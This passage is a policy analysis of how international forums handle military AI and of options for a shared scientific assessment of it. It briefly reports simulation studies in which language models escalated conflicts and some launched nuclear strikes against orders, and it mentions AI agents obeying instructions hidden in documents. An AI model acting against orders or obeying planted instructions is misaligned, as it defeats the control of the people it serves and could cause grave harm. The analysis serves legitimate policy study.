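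Bruun and colleagues report that the group met for ten days in 2025 to go through a draft of the elements of a possible agreement, which the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept updating. The draft had five parts, none of them about how well existing weapons perform: what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, how the laws of war apply, what to prohibit or regulate, how else to help armies obey the law, and who is responsible when something goes wrong.

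The group has made some progress as a legal forum. Its members agree that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. A growing number want to ban the weapons that cannot be used lawfully and restrict the rest. In 2025 most delegations accepted the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", but they disagreed about its legal force. Austria and Pakistan argued that the laws of war already require such control, while the United States called it useful guidance.

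That legal dispute involves a factual question, because how much control a person has over a fast weapon depends on how quickly people can check a target and how often they approve a wrong one. Researchers have studied both, and delegates can cite their work. But nobody in the group is responsible for reviewing the studies and telling the others how strong the evidence is.

The group's mandate ended in 2026, and the convention's members met in Geneva in November to decide what should follow. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the week in detail. Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and some of his account comes from what delegates said in the corridors. A clear majority at first supported negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening the key passages were in square brackets, which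 diplomats use to mark disputed wording. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3:30 on Saturday morning the text no longer contained either.

The Associated Press also reported that the states agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement but acknowledged that it could also be seen as disappointing. The new mandate again concerns the text of an agreement, so the group is unlikely to produce a scientific assessment in the next two years either.

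### The Secretary-General's report

In June 2025 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, published the first UN report on AI in the military domain as a whole. The General Assembly had asked him to collect views on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons, so it covered much more than the Geneva group does. Governments described uses in reconnaissance, logistics, training, cyber defence, peacekeeping and advising commanders.

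His evidence was the submissions he received. Bruun and colleagues count 49, including 31 from member states, about one in six of the UN's members. The year before, 73 states had sent their views on autonomous weapons. Bruun and colleagues infer that governments are better able to discuss autonomous weapons, or at least have more developed positions on them.

The submissions contain claims that a scientific panel could investigate. Some governments wrote that AI would be more accurate than humans. Others warned that it would leave less time for targeting decisions and could lead to miscalculation. Both could be right, since a program may recognise vehicles better than a tired analyst does and still leave the commander who relies on it less time to decide. But the Assembly had asked Guterres only to summarise these views, and governments did not have to support their claims with data.

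In his own conclusions, Guterres urged all nuclear-armed states to agree that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and he recommended a dedicated UN process on military AI. Bruun and colleagues call the report a comprehensive baseline for a policy debate that is still developing. It is a good guide to what governments say about military AI, but it does not cover how often any of these systems fail.

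### The Geneva exchanges of June 2026

The General Assembly followed up the report with three days of informal exchanges in Geneva, from 15 to 17 June 2026. *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, sets out the programme, which was closer to a scientific agenda than anything the UN had organised on the subject before. The sessions covered military AI from design to decommissioning, as well as which tests armed forces use and what those tests miss. One session was about the meaning of "the military domain", a phrase that the resolution on the UN Scientific Panel uses but does not define.

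The eighteen specialists who introduced the sessions came from Tsinghua University in Beijing, the Russian foreign ministry's diplomatic academy, Johns Hopkins University, Microsoft and elsewhere. Judging by their job titles, only about four held engineering or other technical posts, and most of the rest worked on law, diplomacy or security policy. That mix suited a meeting about governance, but a review of how well targeting software works would need more technical specialists.

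In *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, Klare (2026) reports that many participants worried about faster combat decisions, which leave less time for human judgement and could cause accidental escalation or needless civilian deaths. He cites the Maven Smart System, which helped American forces identify targets in Iran during airstrikes between February and April 2026. The United States did not attend the discussion.

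Participants considered measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary information exchanges, but reached no consensus. Russia firmly opposed any binding measure. Participants largely agreed that more talks would be useful.

The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs had to send the Assembly's disarmament committee a factual summary of the exchanges. Such a summary records what speakers said, much as Guterres's report did, and contains no judgment of which speakers had better evidence. The Korean government's *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026) reports that in the autumn the UN adopted another resolution on military AI from South Korea and the Netherlands, the third in three years.

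Two other UN bodies have contributed less. The Security Council held an open debate on AI in September 2025, its third formal meeting on the subject, but did not try to reach a decision. The UN Disarmament Commission, which Russia recommends as the place to discuss military AI, could meet only informally in 2026. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* explains that the United States had opposed putting emerging technologies on its agenda.

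### The REAIM summits and their commission

The REAIM summits on responsible military AI cover a wide range of systems and include companies, which build much of the technology. They mainly produce lists of principles and recommended actions. The 2024 document, REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, encourages legal reviews of weapons, confidence-building measures and the exchange of good practices, and invites companies and researchers to share case studies. The 2026 summit in A Coruña called on governments to assess the risks of military AI in more detail, according to Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, which suggests that delegates considered existing assessments inadequate. Kenya will host the next summit in April 2027.

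The first summit, in 2023, also led to the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, an independent group of experts that published *Responsible by Design* in September 2025. In some ways the commission resembles the group that wrote the Safety Report. Its members come from several regions and disciplines, and one of them, the political scientist Michael Horowitz, used to work on emerging military technology at the Pentagon. Nakamitsu said the commission's composition could be a model for connecting policy choices with research, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Responsible by Design*.

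But the summit asked the commission for short- and long-term recommendations to governments and others, whereas the UN Scientific Panel may not prescribe policy. *Responsible by Design* does discuss the technology's risks and opportunities, but it is a single report of strategic guidance. Military AI changes quickly enough that an assessment of it would need regular new editions, like those of the Safety Report.

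### Research by SIPRI and UNIDIR

Two research institutes do some of the assessment of military AI that diplomats do not. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) publishes studies based on open sources, including a 2020 report by Vincent Boulanin and others on AI and nuclear risk. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva is autonomous and depends on voluntary funding. Both cover far more than autonomous weapons.

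UNIDIR has also collected its own evidence. In *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, Afina (2026) reports on five regional consultations that UNIDIR ran in 2025 to prepare for the third REAIM summit. At each one, participants worked through a fictional scenario about how an army should buy electronic warfare equipment, swarms of reconnaissance drones, and decision-support software. They then prioritized the assurances that an army should require before accepting each system, and UNIDIR compared the answers across regions.

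Because nobody tested a real swarm, these data show only what officials and specialists want suppliers to prove, not whether any supplier could prove it. Afina also reports that participants in every region thought companies played a decisive part in military AI through their choices about design, data, testing and maintenance. If they are right, an assessment would need evidence from those companies as well as from defence ministries.

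The institutes have limits that a formal assessment would have to address. No group of governments reviews their drafts as the Expert Advisory Panel reviews the Safety Report, so a rival state can more easily dismiss an inconvenient finding as one author's opinion. A suspicious government would certainly bring up funding too. South Korea and Spain paid for Afina's study, and Microsoft, which has an agreement to put its AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, helps to fund the UNIDIR programme that produced it. Neither limit shows that the findings are wrong.

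The same few people also contribute to several of these efforts. Giacomo Persi Paoli, who heads UNIDIR's technology programme, advised on and reviewed Afina's report, served the Global Commission as an expert and spoke at the June exchanges. Boulanin helped to write the SIPRI yearbook chapter and also spoke at the exchanges. Their knowledge is valuable, but agreement among these bodies is weaker evidence than it would be if they did not share experts.

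During the June exchanges, UNIDIR opened a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, which will combine research, dialogue and training. The centre may eventually fill part of the gap.

### Talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials can discuss things in private that neither government would publish. They held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In Lima that November, Presidents Biden and Xi promised to maintain human control of nuclear weapons and agreed on the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Each government's account of the meeting included the nuclear promise, but neither account explained what human control meant or how the other side could check it.

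The two governments did not hold a second round of the AI talks before Biden left office. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to start new talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). In September, officials discussed AI during trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive, terms diplomats use for many kinds of meeting.

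AI was also on the agenda when Xi visited the White House later that month (Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). The two-day summit ended without a formal agreement on AI, but shortly before it American officials had announced plans for an incident line on AI risk (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*). One government could use such a line to ask, for example, whether the other had ordered an attack on its networks or had lost control of an AI agent. The line would do little to help either government find out in advance how reliable the other's systems were.

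The Chinese and US armed forces have a separate channel, a working group on crisis communication, which met for the fourth time in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The defence ministry's statement in Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026) gives the group's general purpose as avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation. Discussing military AI would fit that purpose well. But trade negotiators and political leaders have so far held most of the known talks about AI, rather than the officers who run targeting systems.

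Former American officials told Chow that talks on AI safety would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Washington therefore has a good reason to take part, but Beijing has an equally good reason to say little. The transparency-security trade-off applies even in private talks, because each government is disclosing information to its rival. India and Pakistan learn nothing from these talks, even if the two governments do.

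### How the forums compare

| Forum | Main evidence | Systems beyond autonomous weapons | Intelligence and cyber uses | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva expert group | Government positions and specialists' advice | Very few | None | Draft text for an agreement |
| Secretary-General's report, 2025 | 49 written submissions | Many, from logistics to advice for commanders | Lists reconnaissance and cyber defence | Summary of views, with recommendations |
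| Informal exchanges, 2026 | Talks by specialists and national statements | Decision support; AI combined with nuclear, biological and chemical technology | Part of a session on cyber, none on intelligence | Factual summary |
| REAIM and its Global Commission | Expert judgement and consultations | Most military uses | Reconnaissance and some cyber risks | Principles and recommendations |
| SIPRI and UNIDIR | Open sources, consultations and exercises | Most military uses | Some studies | Research reports |
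| US-China channels | Officials' own knowledge | Nuclear decisions and AI incidents | Not public | Political statements |

The first column of evidence explains most of the last column. A forum that collects governments' opinions will produce a summary of those opinions, however good its staff. Only the research institutes start from published evidence, and they choose their subjects one study at a time.

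A new permanent UN body, the Global Mechanism, gives states a separate forum to discuss how they behave towards each other's networks. IISD describes plans for two specialised groups within it, one on particular security problems and one on helping countries build their skills, with outside experts taking part in both. These groups could discuss AI that finds software flaws, but the Mechanism's members are likely to spend most of their time on rules and training, and a state is no more likely to describe its hacking tools there than anywhere else.

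No such forum exists for intelligence analysis. Military forums mention reconnaissance, because drones and satellites supply the information that commanders act on. They do not cover a civilian agency that uses a language model to judge whether a neighbour is preparing for war, even though a mistake there could be as dangerous as a faulty weapon. The gap exists because few international rules govern peacetime spying, so no treaty body has a reason to meet about it.

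### Do separate forums allow more frankness?

Defenders of the present arrangement argue that armed forces will talk more openly with people who understand their work. Bruun and colleagues suggest that states chose Geneva for the June exchanges partly because a decade of debate about autonomous weapons had built up expertise there. A biologist or an economist on the UN Scientific Panel would need time to learn what a Geneva delegate already knows about the laws of war. Covering military and civilian AI together could also bring disputes over weapons into civilian work that is going fairly well.

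Just Security adds that major military powers prefer forums that decide by consensus, where they can block a result. Russia sent a working paper to the June exchanges and said it would accept further talks on military AI, provided they were run by consensus and included all the big powers.

This reasonably explains why states attend, but it doesn't show that they speak frankly. In the programme for the June exchanges, delegations were asked to keep their general remarks to three minutes. At the meeting, Russia called the REAIM process destructive, and China criticised the absent United States for weak oversight of its AI companies. Delegates may have been more candid in informal conversations, but a scientist writing an assessment could not cite those.

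Consensus also affects what a forum can publish. A negotiated text usually drops a disputed passage, as in November 2026, when diplomats in Geneva removed the words that Russia disliked. A scientific report can record the disagreement and let readers judge the evidence on each side. The radiation committee of the 1950s, for example, recorded a divided vote in a footnote and went on working.

Having so many forums also creates practical problems. Just Security warns of "process fatigue", especially for small countries, because the same delegations have to follow UN groups on biological weapons, cyber and outer space. Uncertainty about one forum can also delay decisions about another. Before committing themselves to a new process on military AI in the autumn of 2026, many states wanted to know what would become of the expert group on autonomous weapons, but they could not find out until late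 November.

Frankness may be most valuable in private talks between two governments that fear each other, and expertise may be most valuable in public. The present forums are mostly an awkward mixture of the two, in which officials say publicly what they have been told to say.

### Does anyone assess general-purpose models in military use?

Another complaint is that dividing civilian from military AI leaves nobody to assess the general-purpose models that armies buy from civilian companies. Suppose an army uses a commercial language model to turn hundreds of drone reports into a short list of possible targets, and an officer decides which to attack. The Geneva expert group would probably not count this system as an autonomous weapon, because a person selects the target. The UN Scientific Panel may not study it, and the Safety Report has no chapter on such uses.

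The forums on military AI could discuss the case as an example of decision support. The June exchanges included time for that subject, and one session also covered how civilian models might affect cybersecurity. REAIM's principles would encourage the army to review the system's legality and train the officer. None of these bodies is tasked with finding out how often such a list contains a mistake, or how often officers notice. Just Security's long review of the main forums does not mention general-purpose models.

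Some researchers and government agencies study these models. Simmons-Edler and colleagues discuss military systems built on commercial ones, and *AI Arms and Influence* tested how several models behaved in simulated nuclear crises. Armed forces presumably run their own tests, and the NSA examines unreleased models. But the academic studies are scattered, rival states cannot read the secret results, and no international group has compared the findings and judged which are reliable.

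The gap is partly due to timing. The expert group on autonomous weapons began in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, when people who worried about military AI were mostly thinking of drones. Governments designed the newer forums to discuss policy, and most of these forums treat "military AI" as a single subject without distinguishing models by their origin. Bengio's team did not claim that other forums covered general-purpose models, since the reason they gave in 2024 concerned only narrow military AI.

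## How could military AI be brought into a shared assessment?

No international body regularly reviews the evidence on military AI, so governments that want one to do so would have to widen an existing assessment or start a new one. The most modest plan would rely on published research and require nothing from any armed force. Under the most ambitious, rival governments would show each other restricted test results. More disclosure could answer more of a rival's questions, but it also gives defence ministries better reasons to refuse.

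### A chapter on shared failures

Bengio could add a chapter on failures common to military and civilian AI to the next Safety Report. He decides the report's scope, so no government would need to vote on the addition. Before either current assessment existed, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed a civilian expert commission on frontier AI that could study dual-use capabilities and how to manage them.

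Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, expect military AI to have the same weaknesses as any other AI. Chapter writers would still have to check this for each weakness. They could start with a failure that civilian researchers have documented and identify the military tasks that depend on the same ability. They would then rate their confidence that the failure occurs and, separately, that it carries over to military use. A finding that AI agents obey instructions hidden in documents might rate highly on both, because a staff officer's agent reads documents much as an accountant's does. A finding about cameras on self-driving cars would get a lower rating for military use, because military targets, unlike pedestrians, may use camouflage to avoid being seen.

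There is enough open research to fill a chapter. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Holbrook and others on whether people trust machines too much when lives are at stake. Volunteers in a simulation chose whether to attack targets, and often reversed their choice when a robot disagreed, even though its advice was random. Because volunteers are not trained officers, the chapter would have to treat the result as a warning, not as an estimate of how often officers defer to machines.

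Fujimoto and Benz describe another experiment from 2024, in which researchers put five language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, in charge of imaginary countries. All five escalated conflicts early, sometimes suddenly, but peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and nuclear attacks were rare. A 2025 study of 12 newer models found that some launched nuclear strikes against orders, and that better reasoning did not prevent this. Both studies used simulations, and no army is known to have given a language model that kind of authority.

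A chapter like this would help rivals with general questions about reliability and human control, but it would not tell them how well a particular army's software works or how soon most of its units will have it. It would disclose nothing new, although listing weaknesses in one place could save an attacker some work.

Of the states with nominees, China, India and Israel seem most likely to object, since none of them endorsed the last two REAIM documents. That is weak evidence, because a state that won't endorse principles for its own armed forces might still tolerate a chapter that names no country's systems. The UN Scientific Panel has less freedom than Bengio's team, but it could describe, without mentioning armies, how image recognition fails in unfamiliar terrain, and let defence officials draw their own conclusions.

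### A separate scientific panel

Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, proposed an expert panel on lethal robots in 2013. He wanted specialists in law, robotics, computer science, military operations and other fields to propose a policy framework within a year, according to *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025). Governments chose to hold their own talks in Geneva, which led to the expert group on autonomous weapons.

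The idea came up again in September 2025, a few weeks after the General Assembly created its civilian panel. In *Responsible by Design*, the Global Commission supported "a similar panel focused on AI in the military domain". The brief proposal lists the panel's aims as capacity-building and credible information for policymakers, but includes no rules for appointing members or collecting evidence.

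At least two of the commissioners who put their names to the Commission's brief proposal for a separate military panel have also worked under a military exclusion. Zeng Yi's later report for the World Internet Conference set military uses aside, and Balaraman Ravindran now sits on the UN Scientific Panel, which also excludes them.

Blanchard and Goussac describe a more detailed version, limited to autonomous weapons, after confidential interviews with diplomats from every UN regional group. A standing panel of government or independent experts would report to the General Assembly or the Secretary-General. It would follow developments in the weapons and in how states test and certify them. States could submit information much as they do under the treaties on landmines, cluster munitions and the arms trade.

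The interviewees generally saw such bodies as feasible and low-risk, because states find it easier to agree on an institution than on rules. Some feared that a vague mandate would let a panel drift into other subjects or duplicate existing work. For example, a panel that began by counting test failures might end up judging whether an army had broken the law.

A separate panel would also fit earlier advice about civilian assessments. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that the researchers Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis recommended several complementary reports by different contributors, because states have different priorities and expertise. A military panel could recruit radar engineers and retired officers without displacing the economists and doctors on the civilian one. Serving officers and contractors know more about current systems, but most would need permission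 to speak.

The panel could report at least something on each of the five subjects that matter most to rivals: performance, reliability under attack, human control, links to nuclear command, and speed of deployment. For performance and speed of deployment, it would mostly give broad ranges, with better evidence for countries that publish more. It would publish only information that was already public or that states chose to submit.

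Russia would almost certainly object, judging by its votes on military AI and its complaints about expert reports, and the United States might join it. Neither could stop a majority in the Assembly, but Blanchard and Goussac's interviewees thought any agreement on autonomous weapons needed support from the main military powers, including China, India, Russia and the United States. A scientific panel needs their support less than a treaty does, because officials in Pakistan, for example, could learn from a good summary of how targeting software fails even if Russia and the United States rejected it.

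Supporters would have to choose between a UN panel and an independent one. Several officials told Blanchard and Goussac that their governments avoided initiatives outside the UN, usually citing REAIM, because they did not want such initiatives to replace the UN's work. But a UN panel would probably begin with a divided vote. In October 2026, ABC News reported that the UN was launching an initiative on military AI (*New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*), and supporters could try to attach a panel to it.

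### Effects and means of verification

Scientists could also study military AI without comparing national capabilities, by looking at how it affects civilians and crises and how governments could check each other's promises about it. The nuclear bodies of the Cold War divided their subject in much the same way.

Measuring effects would be useful because governments often argue about different quantities. Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes a month and 10 hit the wrong target. After it adopts targeting software, it carries out 500 a month and 25 hit the wrong target. The error rate has fallen from 10% to 5%, but mistaken strikes have risen from 10 to 25. One government could truthfully say that the software made the army more accurate, and another that it led to more civilian deaths. An assessment that reported both numbers would settle this part of the argument. Armies seldom publish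 how many strikes they make or which ones involved AI, so the scientists might have to give a wide range.

Verification is harder. Fujimoto and Benz give an example from the treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. It banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors distinguished them with equipment that measured neutrons from the warheads, so they didn't have to take a warhead apart. AI has no comparable instrument. Researchers can examine the inner workings of a neural network, but Fujimoto and Benz doubt that the methods for doing so are mature enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

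A panel might make more progress with governments' promises about procedure. If a government said that an officer approves every strike, its systems could record each approval in a log that nobody could alter without leaving a trace. Scientists could study how to secure the log and how little of it an inspector would need to see. Even a perfect log would show only that someone entered an approval, and inspectors would still not know whether that person had time to consider the strike.

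Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose a voluntary group of states that would agree on how to test AI weapons, including how far performance may fall in unfamiliar conditions. Each government would test its own systems with its own staff, so it would not have to disclose sensitive details. That makes the plan easier to accept, but rivals would have to take the results on trust. Under the same proposal, the group could also coordinate audits and verify compliance, which would require much more access.

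This kind of assessment would mainly help rivals judge promises about human control, including control of nuclear weapons. The studies themselves would reveal little, though trials on real equipment could reveal much more. States at war would probably resist any study of civilian deaths. Russia and the United States might also suspect that research on verification was preparation for a treaty. The evidence for this suspicion is only indirect, since both countries objected to possible rules, not research, in the November 2026 talks on autonomous weapons.

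### Data and incident reports from states

Confidence-building measures require more of governments, which have to provide information themselves. Fujimoto and Benz distinguish these measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation, from arms control, which limits weapons. Confidence-building measures may be easier to agree on while governments are still deciding how they want to use AI.

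Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre list such measures in *AI and International Stability* (Center for a New American Security, 2021). The milder ones include talks between armed forces and more openness about how each side tests its systems. States could also mark their autonomous vehicles so that others recognise them, or agree to keep them out of certain areas. The most developed idea is an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement.

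American and Soviet ships and aircraft had a series of dangerous encounters in the 1960s. A 1972 agreement between the two countries set rules for how their forces should behave near each other. The rules borrowed from civilian practice at sea and did not require either navy to explain how its weapons worked. The Global Commission credits the agreement's success to its narrow aim of preventing an accidental encounter from turning into a war that neither side wanted.

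An AI version could set rules for how an uncrewed boat responds when a foreign warship approaches, such as slowing down and never firing first. The other navy could see whether the boat followed them, so nobody would need to inspect its software. The method works less well for a program that advises a general, because outsiders cannot watch it.

The Global Commission wants a legally binding agreement on AI incidents, with some openness in peacetime. It also proposes a shared collection of incident reports and a database of military AI capabilities. Horowitz helped draft the Commission's report, so the Commission's support for an incidents agreement is not independent of his earlier proposal.

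The database might list every tool's name, intended uses, programming techniques and known risks, which is a reasonable request. For weapons, the suggested entries also include code, how the algorithm works, and how troops deploy it. An army could not realistically publish all this, because it would give its enemies much of what they needed to defeat the weapon. The Commission acknowledges elsewhere that forms of documentation designed for civilian AI would have to change for secret systems.

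Incident reports are less revealing, but readers could easily misunderstand them without knowing how many missions each army flew. An army that reports 30 failures in 10,000 missions has a failure rate of 0.3%, lower than the 1% rate of an army that reports 5 failures in 500. But an army at war may want to hide how many missions it flew. Governments could send their reports to a neutral office that published only combined figures, although this would provide little anonymity when only two countries own a type of drone.

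If states reported honestly, these measures would help rivals understand how reliable each other's systems are and how much control humans have over them. They would also reveal patterns of failure and use. If states reported how many systems they had, rivals could also better understand how quickly they were deploying them. One drawback of marking autonomous vehicles is that an enemy would know which ones it could destroy without killing anyone.

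Governments might agree to report and then stop. The UN Register of Conventional Arms has asked states since the early 1990s to report their imports and exports of major weapons. More than 120 did so in its best years, but far fewer do now. China stopped for about a decade because the United States had reported arms sales to Taiwan. New START, which required American and Russian officials to exchange data on their nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, so Russia is unlikely to start reporting on its military AI. Voluntary rules for encounters at sea have better prospects than a database of weapons.

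### Direct exchange of restricted findings

Two rival governments could share restricted findings with each other instead of going through the public assessment. Small technical teams might meet in private and exchange warnings about failures that could start a war by accident. They could also agree on a set of test images that neither army uses. Each side would run its own software on the images and share only the number of errors.

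The United States and China would have most to discuss where they use related technology. A hidden flaw in Meta's Llama models, for example, could affect the tools that developers in both countries have built from them. Each government would have to decide whether it gained more from warning its rival or from exploiting the flaw. It would be more likely to warn its rival if the flaw could cause a false alarm about a nuclear attack than if it only slowed the rival's logistics.

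Rivals would discount a government's good test results, but they would usually find an admission of failure more convincing because it harms the government that makes it. A government could still invent a weakness to lure an enemy into a mistake, so an admission is not proof.

India and Pakistan show that bitter rivals can keep exchanging a narrow set of information. Every January since 1992, they have swapped lists of their nuclear facilities under an agreement not to attack those facilities. The lists are not public, and each side learns from them which places to avoid but very little about how strong the other is.

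Exchanging test results for targeting software would be much more sensitive, because each government would be giving restricted information directly to the state most likely to use it. Each could in principle get any of its questions answered, but only the two governments would see the results. A published assessment would benefit only if both agreed to release a summary.

There is strong evidence of resistance from the United States and China. A US law passed in 1999 restricts contacts with the Chinese military that could expose sensitive subjects, including surveillance, reconnaissance and the release of classified information. In August 2022 China cancelled several military talks with the United States after the Speaker of the House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and the two countries did not agree to resume high-level military contacts until November 2023. If an exchange on military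 AI also stopped whenever relations worsened, the two governments would lose it when they needed it most.

### How the plans compare

| Plan | What rivals could learn about | What it would reveal | Likely objectors | Evidence that they would object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapter on shared failures | Reliability and human control, in general | Nothing beyond published research | Possibly China, India and Israel | Weak; inferred from REAIM |
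| Separate scientific panel | All five subjects, mostly as broad ranges | Published evidence and what states submit | Russia, probably the United States | Strong for Russia, moderate for the United States |
| Effects and verification | Civilian harm and promises about human control | Little from studies, more from trials | States at war, Russia, the United States | Indirect; based on opposition to binding rules |
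| Data and incident reports | Reliability, human control and perhaps speed of deployment | Patterns of failure and use | Russia, and most armies if asked for technical details | Moderate; based on earlier reporting schemes |
| Direct exchange | Potentially anything, but only for two governments | Restricted results, to a rival | Defence and intelligence agencies, the US Congress | Strong for the United States and China |

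Governments could combine these plans. A chapter on shared failures needs no new institution and could appear first. If states later reported incidents, a scientific panel could analyse the reports.

### The review of the Global Digital Compact

Paragraph 12 of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (resolution 79/325, 2025) allows the Assembly to decide on the "continuation of the terms of reference" of the UN Scientific Panel during the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact. The review takes place in the Assembly's eighty-second session, which runs from September 2027 to September 2028.

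The paragraph does not mention widening the mandate, and it would let the Assembly extend the present terms, including the military limit. But the Assembly can change its own resolutions, and a review at which governments are already discussing the Panel's future is the obvious time to seek a wider mandate.

Before the review, the co-chairs of the second Global Dialogue, in May 2027, must consult governments on priorities for AI governance and pass the results to the review. The Dialogue is also limited to the non-military domain, so the co-chairs could refuse to discuss military AI in those consultations. A government that wanted to widen the mandate might have to raise the issue at the review or in the disarmament committee.

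Governments could remove the limit or adopt a narrower one, such as one that excludes only systems with an exclusively military purpose. They could also leave the Panel as it is and create a separate one for military AI. If states treated the change as a matter of international peace and security, the UN Charter would require a two-thirds majority of those voting. Going by the 2025 vote on military AI, supporters could lose many votes and still reach that majority.

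The current members' terms end on 11 February 2029, according to IISD. If the Assembly widened the mandate in early 2028, members chosen for their civilian expertise would work under the wider mandate for about a year. The Assembly could instead apply the change only to the next Panel, and the open call for members could then invite specialists in military systems.

At least one government is already defending the mandates that the Assembly gave the Panel and the Dialogue. Mexico voted for Russia's November 2026 draft on AI governance but, EconoTimes reported, also asked governments to respect those mandates.

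### The case for leaving the exclusion alone

The civilian Panel is new, and its supporters have good reason to fear that widening its mandate could damage work that is already useful. Tony Oweke, a former negotiator for developing countries, writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that bodies like the Panel depend on a "fragile equilibrium". Their scientists have to pay attention to politics for governments to listen to them, but nobody will trust them if they take instructions from governments.

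The Panel could lose members, because although they serve in a personal capacity, that would not protect them from secrecy laws at home. In 2024 Russian courts sentenced two specialists in hypersonic flight to 14 and 15 years in prison for treason, although colleagues insisted the material they had shared abroad contained no secrets. A Russian computer scientist who helped write a chapter on autonomous drones would have to take that risk seriously, even if every source were public. Scientists in China and Iran might also decide the work was not worth the danger. If these members resigned or kept quiet, the Panel would lose the non-Western participation that makes it more than a Western project.

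The panel could also lose access to AI companies, which may be less willing to talk to it if it might study their defence contracts. Four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to Oweke, and some of those companies sell to the Pentagon. These members might have to stay out of the military chapters, where their knowledge would be especially useful.

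The most serious threat may be to the Panel's independence. If the Assembly reopened the mandate to add military AI, governments could also reopen their old argument about how much influence they should have over the Panel. Defence ministries would have a new reason to demand a say in who joins and what the Panel publishes. The UN's climate reports take six or seven years to produce, and governments approve their summaries. Oweke notes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. The AI Panel wrote its first report in about three months, and it could not keep up that pace if every government's lawyers had to check the sections on military AI.

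None of this has happened, and there is less American goodwill to lose than there was in 2025. But including military AI could harm a body that already produces reports, and the benefits would depend on military evidence that may turn out to be thin.

These objections apply mainly to widening the UN Panel's mandate. A chapter in the Safety Report would not reopen the UN resolution, and a separate military panel would let the civilian panel's members avoid the subject. But the military panel would still compete with the civilian one for money and experts, and a Russian scientist who joined it would face the same secrecy laws.
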